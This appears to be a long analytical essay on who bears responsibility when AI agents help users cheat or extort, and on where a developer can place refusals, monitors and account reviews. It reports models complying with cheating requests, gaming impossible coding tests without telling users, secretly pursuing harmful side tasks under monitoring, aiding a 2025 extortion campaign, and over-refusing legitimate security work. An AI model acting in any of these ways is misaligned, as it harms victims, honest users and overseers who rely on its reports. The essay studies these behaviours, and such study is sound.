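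The program behind the dial picked reports at random and raised or lowered them until the total reached a target set by the dial. It didn't weigh any options, so people cheated more even without a machine that could really make decisions. They only needed a way to ask for the proceeds without describing the cheating. A user who tells an AI agent to make money by any means has the same excuse, and the agent may be much better at finding a dishonest method. The excuse was less useful to the 2025 extortionist, who had openly chosen extortion.

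In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions for the die task asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for AI. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, when the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time, while human agents complied 42 per cent of the time, even though they could earn a bonus by doing so.

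The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to report their income, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. GPT-4 followed 61 per cent of the instructions to declare nothing, while human agents followed 26 per cent. This time people asked for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 83 per cent of their income on average, compared with 85 per cent for human agents.

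Cheating over a few cents is weak evidence about who would commit extortion. The comparison between human and AI agents is more relevant to crime. People who want help with something dishonest have always risked being refused, but the models in these studies usually complied.

### Reminders and prohibitions

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether an added message, or guardrail, would make models refuse to cheat. They tried three wordings for the die task:

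- a general reminder that "dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity";
- a specific reminder that reporting the die inaccurately is dishonest;
- a prohibition, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances".

The researchers put each guardrail message either in the system prompt, where a company gives a model its standing instructions, or at the end of the user's own message. Without a guardrail, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 per cent. All six combinations of message and position made GPT-4 refuse most of the time. The other three models kept complying with most requests unless the prohibition appeared at the end of the user's message. Scientific American describes the effect of the general reminder as negligible to moderate.

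The prohibition in the user's message also worked best in the tax task, where models complied less often to begin with. The specific reminder had no clear effect there in the system prompt. The most effective guardrail is also the hardest to use widely, because no one who wants to cheat will add a prohibition to the request. A company would have to insert it automatically and anticipate each form of cheating in order to name it.

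These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current ones. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested newer models on coding tasks that a contradictory test made impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent, and these three models clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27 per cent of the cases where they cheated. The results show that recent models differ too much for one figure to describe them all, but the experiment does not replicate the die task, because nobody asked the models to cheat.

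### Supervising without a choice

People who supervise an AI system may also feel more or less responsible depending on what it lets them do. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions. Some participants could choose any of them, while for others an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one. They could also reject every action, though they rarely did.

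In an experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those who had two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. This slightly overstates their result, which shows that participants without a choice felt less responsible, not that they felt no responsibility. They acknowledge that their participants were not experts and that nothing real was at stake.

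The AI in the experiment never blocked the correct action, so people with only one option made the best decisions. Removing options improved performance only when it left a single one. A company could try to get this benefit while still keeping its staff feeling responsible by offering an obviously bad alternative beside the recommended option, but Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". An office worker who must either approve an agent's message or miss a deadline has roughly this kind of choice.

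### From judgements to responsibility

These results don't settle the philosophical debate about a responsibility gap, which concerns whether anyone *deserves* blame. Carro and Lagnado say that their results count against a gap because participants continued to blame people even when the AI chose the means, but people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

In several of the experiments, something besides actual responsibility must have affected participants' judgments. Henry asked for money in the same words whether the story described the AI as one system or as a model and a tool, so the description cannot have made him less to blame. The victim of the leaked manuscript did not become more careless when a participant learned that an AI cannot be liable. In the drone experiment, every available action in the last round led to a crash. Participants with six options felt more responsible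 than those with one, but if they were thinking of that crash, they had no more power to prevent it.

A defender of such studies could reply that philosophers rely on intuitions too. The argument that a moneylender is to blame for windows his hired man breaks, for example, depends on readers sharing that judgement. That is a fair point, and a judgement that many people share is some evidence about what is right. But it is much weaker evidence if it changes with a detail that everyone would, on reflection, call irrelevant. Blame for a user who orders a crime stayed high across the bank stories, so it deserves more weight than the scores for a user who only asked for money.

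Findings about behaviour can bear more directly on responsibility by changing what a company can foresee. After the die experiments, a company that offers a profit setting without any safeguard can hardly claim not to have known that customers might use it to cheat.

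## Whether a model should refuse its user

A company that can foresee customers using its model to cheat or extort could train the model to refuse. According to the obedient-design claim, the model should instead obey, and the law should deal with misuse. Someone who accepts this claim can still think an extortionist belongs in prison, because the claim is about whether the model or the law should stop him.

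### The case for obedience

Adults have a right to run their own affairs, and most tools leave them free to do so. A word processor lets people write resignation letters they will regret or pamphlets against the government, and few people think its maker should have a say in what they write. As people do more of their work through AI models, a refusal becomes more like a ban.

Makers also lack the standing to police their users. They are not elected, and users usually have no one to appeal to when a model refuses a request. Since a few companies supply most of the models people use, one company's opinion on a disputed moral question can restrict millions of people who reasonably disagree with it.

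A model rarely knows who is asking. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, acknowledges that Claude typically can't verify what users say about themselves. A request to find the weak points in a hospital's network reads the same whether it comes from a security tester the hospital has hired or from a thief. A refusal can delay an honest tester who has a deadline, while the thief can lie, reword the request or download a model without safeguards. Refusals can hinder public bodies too. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

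On this view, punishment should be left to the law. Courts hear both sides, presume innocence and can correct their mistakes on appeal, whereas a model decides in seconds based on one person's account. Similarly, the "cab-rank rule" requires English barristers to take cases in their field however much they dislike the client, because a fair trial shouldn't depend on whether a lawyer approves of the client.

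But the cab-rank rule applies to defending a client over a past crime, and barristers may not help a client plan a new one. A maker could likewise promise that its model will obey every request, or only every lawful one. The promise limited to lawful requests is much easier to defend, and in 2026 the US government demanded something close to it.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

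The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026. According to the District Court, he called its concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

The Department's position came close to the neutral-tool view. According to Semafor, the military thought it should decide how to use AI models, as it does with any other weapon or technology it buys. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Department had "no interest" in either prohibited use. But he also said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Breaking Defense reported.

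Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance because the law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and could choose another supplier, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to drop the limits.

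On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that he would designate it a supply chain risk. The formal designations followed in March, under two different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them:

- *California.* On 27 August the District Court ruled for Anthropic on one designation. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the law. It also noted that the Department was free to choose its AI supplier.
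- *Washington, D.C.* On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the legal definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes it. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product.

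On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

Neither court had to decide whether a maker *ought* to obey its customers. The limits were also contract terms, which the model did not enforce. The District Court found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once the Department had it. The appeals court was more worried about design. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Department considered necessary. On that reasoning, a maker's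 ability to train a model to refuse can be a security risk.

The government's best argument is that Americans can vote out a president who misuses surveillance but not Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a military can't plan properly if a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Under Secretary Emil Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Department to phone them in real time for exceptions to the two limits. If so, this would have been uncomfortably close to a veto, though the District Court found no evidence that the company sought any other role in operations.

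Declining to supply something is still different from forbidding it. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Anthropic offered to help the Department move to one of them. The argument about standing would be much stronger if Anthropic were the only supplier, or if every supplier refused the same thing, because private companies would then be deciding a public question. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, went further in a brief defending Anthropic, arguing that the US Constitution protects a company's choice of safeguards as it protects speech.

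The surveillance example is a stronger objection to designing models that obey their users. A maker can leave misuse to the law only if the law covers it, and here each purchase of records is legal, though Congress may never have considered the result. Defenders of obedience would rightly say that Congress could change the law, but until it does, the maker of an obedient model helps to build surveillance that the law doesn't yet cover.

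### What is wrong with obedience

The right to run one's own affairs doesn't include a right to other people's help in harming someone else. A printer who refuses to print forged banknotes isn't claiming authority over the customer. If a user wants help extorting a charity's donors, the user is the one interfering in other people's affairs.

When a model can't tell what its user intends, it has more reason to be cautious than to obey. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to check a network for weak points, and 990 have permission. If helping gives each honest user 1 unit of benefit and lets each of the other ten do 20 units of extra damage, helping everyone has a net benefit of 990 − 200 = 790 units, so the model should help. Now suppose 1,000 people upload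 a charity's private accounts and ask for a ransom note with a deadline, and only 50 are preparing a training exercise. With the same figures, the net benefit is 50 − 19,000 = −18,950 units, so the model should refuse all of them, even though it can't tell which 50 are honest.

The figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Askell and colleagues apply the idea to Claude. They would have it refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. They would also have it help with some tasks even if most users had bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

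The law relies on private parties to help prevent harm. It requires pharmacists to check prescriptions and banks to report suspicious payments, because punishing someone afterwards is a poor substitute. Victims of the 2025 extortion campaign had only a few days to pay, and a court in another country can do little in that time.

Obedient models would also remove a little-noticed check on crime, since criminals have usually needed accomplices and some accomplices refuse. In die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents refused instructions to cheat much more often than GPT-4 did. Askell and colleagues worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have needed to seize power illegitimately. They want Claude to refuse to help, even if Anthropic gives the order, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

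Even after these replies, the honest tester still has a legitimate complaint. A maker can reduce the problem by checking credentials and giving wider access to people who need it, as eventually happened with the Centers for Disease Control. But some honest people will always look suspicious, and Askell and colleagues are right that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically safe.

### Is the maker complicit?

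To be complicit is to share in a wrong that someone else commits. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind, but each crew still took part in destroying it.

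Kutz's principle rules out the excuse that a criminal would have found help elsewhere, but only for people who meant to take part in the crime. Anthropic didn't mean to take part in extortion, just as a shopkeeper who sells knives to the public doesn't mean to take part in a stabbing. Anthropic's product helped choose the threats, but that alone would not make the company an intentional participant.

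Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require less for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that people can be complicit if they contribute to a wrong that they knew about or should have known about, even if they didn't want it to happen. The blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing and how much the contribution matters. Lepora and Goodin multiply these factors, then add more blame if the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

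By this test, the maker of a model that chooses threats is more involved than a seller of knives. The seller supplies a sharp edge, and the murderer decides everything else. A model that reads a charity's accounts and proposes threatening its donors supplies part of the plan, fits it to that victim, and does so during the crime, often on computers its maker controls. But the maker isn't necessarily more to blame. Because the factors multiply, a large contribution adds little blame if the maker took reasonable precautions and the user lied convincingly.

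An AI developer is more like an agency that sends consultants to clients it has never met than like a knife shop. If a consultant drafts a ransom note because the agency trained its staff to do whatever a client asks, the agency can't say it only supplied a tool. It sold planning, and it decided which plans its staff would make.

None of this requires the model to be a moral agent. A breath-test lock doesn't understand why drunk driving is wrong, and the duty to fit one would fall on people. Similarly, a maker can design a model to refuse so that the maker doesn't take part in a crime. If the model *were* a moral agent, the case for letting it refuse would be stronger, because designing it to obey would also force it to do wrong. Askell and colleagues write as though Claude might be a moral agent, and want it to avoid "being morally responsible" for harmful acts. But they also explain that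 they use human terms because Claude learned to reason largely from human writing. Their standards could guide its behaviour even if it deserved neither praise nor blame.

### Instructed or uninstructed, direct or facilitated

Askell and colleagues draw two distinctions that bear on strategic choices. Output is *instructed* if a user or the company deploying the model explicitly asked for it, and *uninstructed* if the model supplied it on its own judgement. They generally hold uninstructed output to a higher standard. They also generally consider *direct* harm, which the model does itself, worse than *facilitated* harm, which another person freely does with the model's help.

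Each distinction comes with a human example. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks in. Askell and colleagues add that all four people may have behaved wrongly in some sense.

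In the adviser example, the client giving the instruction also owns the money, so she can choose to risk it. An extortionist can't consent on the donors' behalf. An instruction therefore excuses the adviser much more than it would excuse a model that harms someone outside the conversation, where it shows only who thought of the harm.

Together, the distinctions give four ways for a model to take part in an extortion:

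| | Facilitated: the user carries out the threat | Direct: the model carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructed: the user chose the threat** | The user dictates a ransom note and asks the model to correct the grammar, then sends it | The user dictates the note and the agent sends it |
| **Uninstructed: the model chose the threat** | The model proposes threatening the donors, and the user reads the note and sends it | The user says only "get money out of them", and the agent chooses the threat and sends it |

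We can now work through the 2025 campaign:

1. The extortionist explicitly asked for help with making money from stolen data. To that extent, what the model did was instructed.
2. The extortionist apparently did not specify which threats to make. When the model proposed approaching a charity's donors, that idea came from its own judgement, so this part of its output was uninstructed.
3. If the extortionist read the proposal and freely decided to act on it, the harm was facilitated.
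4. If the proposal took effect without anyone reconsidering it, no free human choice of that threat came between the model and the victim, so the harm was closer to direct. When the agent itself copied the files, that harm was direct whoever had planned it.
5. The more of the means a user leaves to the model, therefore, the further its conduct moves towards uninstructed, direct harm, which Askell and colleagues judge most strictly.

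On these distinctions, a model has more reason to refuse a vague order than one that dictates every step, because the vague order requires the model to contribute more. A defender of the neutral-tool view would expect the opposite, since a user who gives a vague order might seem to have taken less from the model.

The distinction in step 2 between what the user instructs and what the model decides seems to be a matter of degree. One could object that a user who says "choose a threat" has explicitly asked for one, so perhaps whatever threat the model picks is instructed. But the user asked only for some threat, and the model still decided to involve the donors.

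A criminal should not get more help by writing a more detailed order. A model should refuse to polish a ransom note even if the user dictated it, because the note is still part of a crime. The distinctions matter more in borderline cases. Suppose a landlord asks a model for a firm letter to a tenant who owes three months' rent. The model may write that the landlord will go to court if the landlord intends to. It shouldn't add, on its own initiative, a threat to tell the tenant's employer about the debt.

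Askell and colleagues think that someone who gives false context to get help is at least partly responsible for the result, and that Claude behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of what it knows. The extortionist's cover story could therefore excuse Claude's part in some of the break-ins, but not in the ransom notes. In a simpler example, they say Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want to kill their sister with it. Claude may stay wary even if that person then claims to have been joking.

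Anthropic published this text on 21 January 2026, months after the campaign, so the derivation applies the text's standards in hindsight and doesn't show what instructions the model had in 2025. Askell and colleagues also expect the text to change in important ways.

### The Model Spec and law-following AI

OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, relies more on an order of authority. Under the December 2025 version, a model puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the company deploying it, then the user's. It should pursue only goals that follow from those instructions, and it should not act as an enforcer of law or morality. This is closer to obedient design than Anthropic's approach, but OpenAI's rules still forbid the model to help with illicit activity, so it should refuse the extortionist.

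OpenAI also allows a model to translate or analyse sensitive material that a user provides, even where it would not write such material from scratch, unless the user is clearly planning to do harm. For agents, the Model Spec adds limits that the user agrees to in advance, including which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop and ask. Those limits would matter most to an honest user whose agent, told only to earn money, comes up with a blackmail plan on its own.

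In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose taking the standard for refusal from the law instead of from a company. They would design AI agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them, unlike what they call an "AI henchman", which would commit crimes on request. They would place legal duties on agents without giving them rights, just as a maker can design a machine to refuse without assuming that it can be guilty.

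Designing agents to follow the law is the best available answer to the complaint that a model has no standing to refuse its user. When such an agent refuses to commit blackmail, it applies a law that a legislature passed and that its user already had to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues are especially concerned about governments, because officials who refuse illegal orders protect the public, and a government could replace them with AI agents that obey those orders. But a law-following agent still has to judge facts. Breaking into a network is legal if the owner has agreed to it, so a user who convincingly lies about having permission could deceive this agent too.

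### When the law is unjust or unclear

Suppose a government makes it a crime to shelter refugees, and a church asks an AI agent to arrange beds and transport for a family. If the agent must follow that law, it has to refuse. OpenAI's ban on illegal activity also favors refusal. Askell and colleagues list the rule of law as one of many values for Claude to weigh, alongside the protection of vulnerable people, so Claude might help, but nobody could be sure in advance.

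Suppose the government legally buys phone records and asks a model to work out which churches are hiding people. A duty to obey the law wouldn't require the model to refuse or to help, since people may decline many things that are legal, and a maker could add further limits to law-following. OpenAI's published principles already list persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate. OpenAI nevertheless announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's support for checks on power need not depend on the law requiring them, partly because laws may fail to anticipate what AI can do.

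When the law is merely unclear, an agent can often explain the doubt and ask, as a careful employee would. This works less well if the person it asks benefits from the doubt. A law-following agent would need a way to reach a lawyer or a court, or a rule about how likely a crime must be before the agent stops.

If a model may refuse lawful requests, its maker partly decides which laws are unjust. The complaint about standing therefore returns when refusal goes beyond the law. A maker can answer some of it by keeping such limits few and stating them openly, so that customers can object or go elsewhere. Anthropic's two military limits met that standard. A model that secretly did worse work for customers its maker disliked would violate it, and a military would have good reason to fear such a model, though the District Court found no sign that Anthropic had planned this.

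## Where in a long task a refusal can act

When someone asks a chatbot for a ransom note, the request is plainly harmful, so the model can refuse at once. An AI agent may work on one instruction for hours, and the harmful choice may arise only partway through. In the 2025 extortion campaign, Claude could plan how to threaten an organisation's donors only after it had read the stolen files. By then the break-in had already happened, but Claude could still refuse to write the plan.

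A developer can intervene at four places: the opening request, the moment of a strategic choice, the whole course of the task, and the user's account across many sessions. Later checks are usually based on better evidence, but more harm may already have happened by then.

Suppose two people ask an agent to find out how far an intruder could get into a hospital's network. One works for a security firm the hospital has hired, and the other is an extortionist. The table follows both jobs.

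| Place | Authorised test | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | The tester says the hospital has agreed to the test | The extortionist sends the same message |
| Strategic choice | The agent reaches the patient records, and the tester wants a few as proof | The extortionist wants all of them, and asks which ones the hospital would pay most to keep private |
| Whole course | The job ends with a list of repairs for the hospital | The job ends with a demand and a deadline |
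| Account | Each new job has a client and a contract | Each new job has a victim |

### The opening request

At the start, the model has only the user's message and any standing instructions, though it can ask for more information. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. Answering takes the hospital's tester a few seconds, but the extortionist can lie.

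Askell and colleagues treat a reply as a policy for 1,000 imagined senders, and the best policy depends heavily on how the message is worded. In their example, people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to combine. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making the gas. But the tester and the extortionist send identical messages, so no policy can help one and refuse the other. With 990 honest senders and ten criminals, as in the earlier example, the better policy is to help them all.

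Models can do better when a request is openly harmful. Anthropic (2026) gave its models 61 cyber-related requests that broke its rules, such as requests to write malware, and ran each one ten times in Claude Code. It also gave them control of a computer and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and large-scale abuse. The table shows how often each model refused in these tests, which Anthropic published in autumn 2026.

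| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9 per cent of 61 sensitive but permitted security requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, refused only 66.6 per cent of the harmful requests and helped with 88.7 per cent of the permitted ones. So a new model can refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor while also helping with more permitted ones.

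Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. A table of Anthropic's results on the web page *Claude Code* shows a similar pattern. Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.7 per cent of malicious tasks and completed 92.8 per cent of permitted ones, while Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.9 per cent and completed 97.5 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because only Sonnet 4.6 had an extra reminder in its instructions.

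At a refusal rate of 85 per cent, more than 15 per cent of criminals may get help, because they can try again. If each attempt were independent, the chance of five refusals in a row would be 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent. But a model probably refuses some requests every time and often helps with others, so repetition may matter less than this calculation suggests. The autumn tests also left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, which should stop more requests. However, the tests measured responses to requests that broke the rules from the start, unlike the extortionist's opening message.

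Those extra safeguards can hinder honest users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a filter that passes some sensitive queries to a weaker model. Anthropic set it cautiously at the launch in June and said it acted in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. But according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100 per cent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. That figure is more relevant to the hospital's tester than the average. SC Media reported that the security specialist Matt Suiche complained that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards.

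Refusing single requests works less well when users give false context or split a task into harmless-looking parts, because a single message may then contain nothing to refuse. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that whether an output is harmful depends on its context, which the model often lacks. A phishing email, which tricks people into revealing passwords or opening a harmful file, can read like ordinary business correspondence. The danger is in the link or attachment, which the model may never handle. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model, for example in the systems that scan incoming email.

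Anthropic's tests suggest that safety depends partly on how a company deploys a model. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions it had on the company's website than without them. Askell and colleagues also write that Claude need not behave as if it were the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the companies that use Claude have their own safeguards. Those safeguards make it more reasonable to help 990 honest testers even if that means also helping ten criminals. The argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download and run alone, since nobody may be checking what happens next.

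Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better to writing a single email than to a long task. An agent that has read the hospital's files and been told to find the most damaging ones has much of the context that an AI writing a single email lacks, though it still can't confirm that the hospital agreed to the test.

### The moment of a strategic choice

Once the agent reaches the patient records, the two users' instructions differ. The 1,000-user test can now have a different result, because it applies to everyone who would plausibly have sent the whole conversation so far.

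Suppose nine of the ten extortionists ask which records the hospital would pay most to keep private. Five of the 990 testers also ask, perhaps to show the hospital's board how serious the danger is. Criminals were 1 per cent of the original group, but they are 9 of the 14 people who ask this question, or 64 per cent. If help is again worth 1 unit to each honest user and lets each criminal do 20 units of harm, answering has a net value of 5 − 180 = −175 units. The agent should refuse, even though it was right to help with the opening request. These figures are invented too, but a request that criminals make much more often than honest users will raise the odds that the person asking is a criminal.

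Models can change course when they learn more. In Anthropic's child-safety tests, Claude Opus 5 sometimes accepted an innocent-sounding explanation at first and refused when the user's bad intent became clear. Those tests were conversations, though, and a model that is hours into a technical job may be less likely to reconsider it.

Checks at this point delay honest users. A tester who leaves an agent running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped at one o'clock to ask about a handful of records. Askell and colleagues count unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault. A check also comes too late to prevent the break-in, and it may reveal nothing if the user makes the strategic choices alone. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, chose their own targets.

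In August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a training method used for GPT-5 that lets a model act without having to guess who the user is. Earlier training had taught models to judge a request, largely by the user's apparent intent, and then either help fully or refuse. The newer method focuses mainly on the harm the output could do, whoever receives it. It rewards helpful answers but penalises content that breaks OpenAI's safety rules, with larger penalties for more serious breaches. A model can therefore answer in full, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer.

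In the hospital job, a safe completion might be a copy of three records with the names removed. That would prove to the hospital that an intruder could reach its data, which is usually all the tester needs, and it would give the extortionist much less to threaten with. But an action is harder to adjust than a written explanation, where a model can leave out the details. The agent has to find a smaller action that still serves the honest purpose, and sometimes there isn't one.

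### The whole course of the task

A check on the whole task can reveal a harmful pattern in steps that look harmless on their own. Scanning a network, copying a database and looking up a hospital's insurance cover each have innocent explanations, but few honest jobs need all three. Checking the whole task is therefore the most direct way to catch a harmful task that has been split into steps within one session. Askell and colleagues think that treating replies as policies can also help with split tasks, presumably because it draws attention to the pattern of requests.

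Checking each step separately can interrupt many harmless jobs. Suppose a filter wrongly stops one harmless step in 1,000, and a job takes 500 steps. If the mistakes are independent, about 39 per cent of harmless jobs would be stopped at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). A monitor that judges the steps together could tolerate one odd command and intervene only when several suggest the same harmful purpose.

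There is some evidence that monitors work better when they can read a model's reasoning, the notes it writes before it acts. Anthropic tested whether models could secretly carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job. The models almost never succeeded when a monitor could read their reasoning. When it couldn't, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time on one test and Haiku 5.5 6 per cent of the time. These tests differ from the hospital job, where the user, not the model, is hiding something. Still, an agent's notes about which patients' records would frighten the hospital most would be useful evidence of extortion.

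Monitoring the whole task also means that a record of the hospital's weaknesses, and perhaps some of its patients' data, passes through another company's systems. The pattern may not be clear until most of the extortion has taken place. If the extortionist writes the demand without the AI, the monitor will miss it, and the record will end with a copied database, which a careless tester might also have made.

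### The account across many sessions

A developer that reviews an account over several months can compare one job with another. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or possible impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them so that a user who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a meaningful score.

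Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of techniques a user tried was no better a guide. The group behind GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to orchestration, meaning the way the group connected Claude to hacking tools so that Claude could carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

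The 54 users who had a model help them move between computers inside a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study to 56 per cent in the second, although Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The finding about orchestration is plausible but rests mainly on GTG-1002, because the standard list of hacking techniques has no category for orchestration. The score also counts the model's contribution, so users who delegate more will tend to score higher almost by definition. More importantly, the study included only banned accounts, so it doesn't show that orchestration distinguishes criminals from honest testers. The hospital's tester may connect an agent to the same tools and let it work through the same stages. Orchestration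 may still help a developer decide which criminals to investigate first.

A developer can make that distinction by checking who its users are. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, and organisations that do beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Such checks supply some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. They also mean some paperwork and delay for the hospital's tester, and a freelancer may find it harder to qualify than a large firm. Approval covers an organisation in general rather than each job its staff take on.

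Reviewing accounts requires keeping records. Anthropic now keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models of similar ability, according to SC Media. A hospital may not want a description of its weaknesses kept on someone else's servers for that long.

An account's history can also mislead. In one case that Anthropic describes, attackers stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone reviewing that account would have found an honest customer's history, and closing it would have cut off a victim. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security weaknesses to two companies the attacker was also extorting, which suggests that a record of legitimate security work doesn't rule out an attack. Account reviews also usually lead to a ban only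 after some harm has been done, as in the 2025 extortion campaign.

### Declining part of a task

A model can also refuse part of a job and do the rest. It might find a weakness in the hospital's network and explain how to repair it, but decline to choose which patients to expose or to write a threat. Askell and colleagues allow this as long as Claude is open about it. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it must not deliberately do poor work while implying that it did its best. A tester who knows what was left out can do that part or ask someone else, whereas a secretly weakened test could leave the hospital believing that its network was safe.

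A model may have the most reason to refuse the part of a task that a criminal least needs help with. Proposing a new threat is worse for a model to do than finding a weakness, but most people can write a threatening letter, while few can break into a hospital's network. A model that finds a way in and then refuses to write the letter has already given the most useful help. Refusing part of the task is therefore no substitute for checking whether the user has permission to test the network.

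Refusing to sort the stolen files would do more to hinder the extortionist. A person might need weeks to read 100,000 records and pick out the most damaging, and might not know the language. The refusal would hardly affect the tester, because a hospital can repair its network without knowing which records are most damaging.

### When stopping does harm

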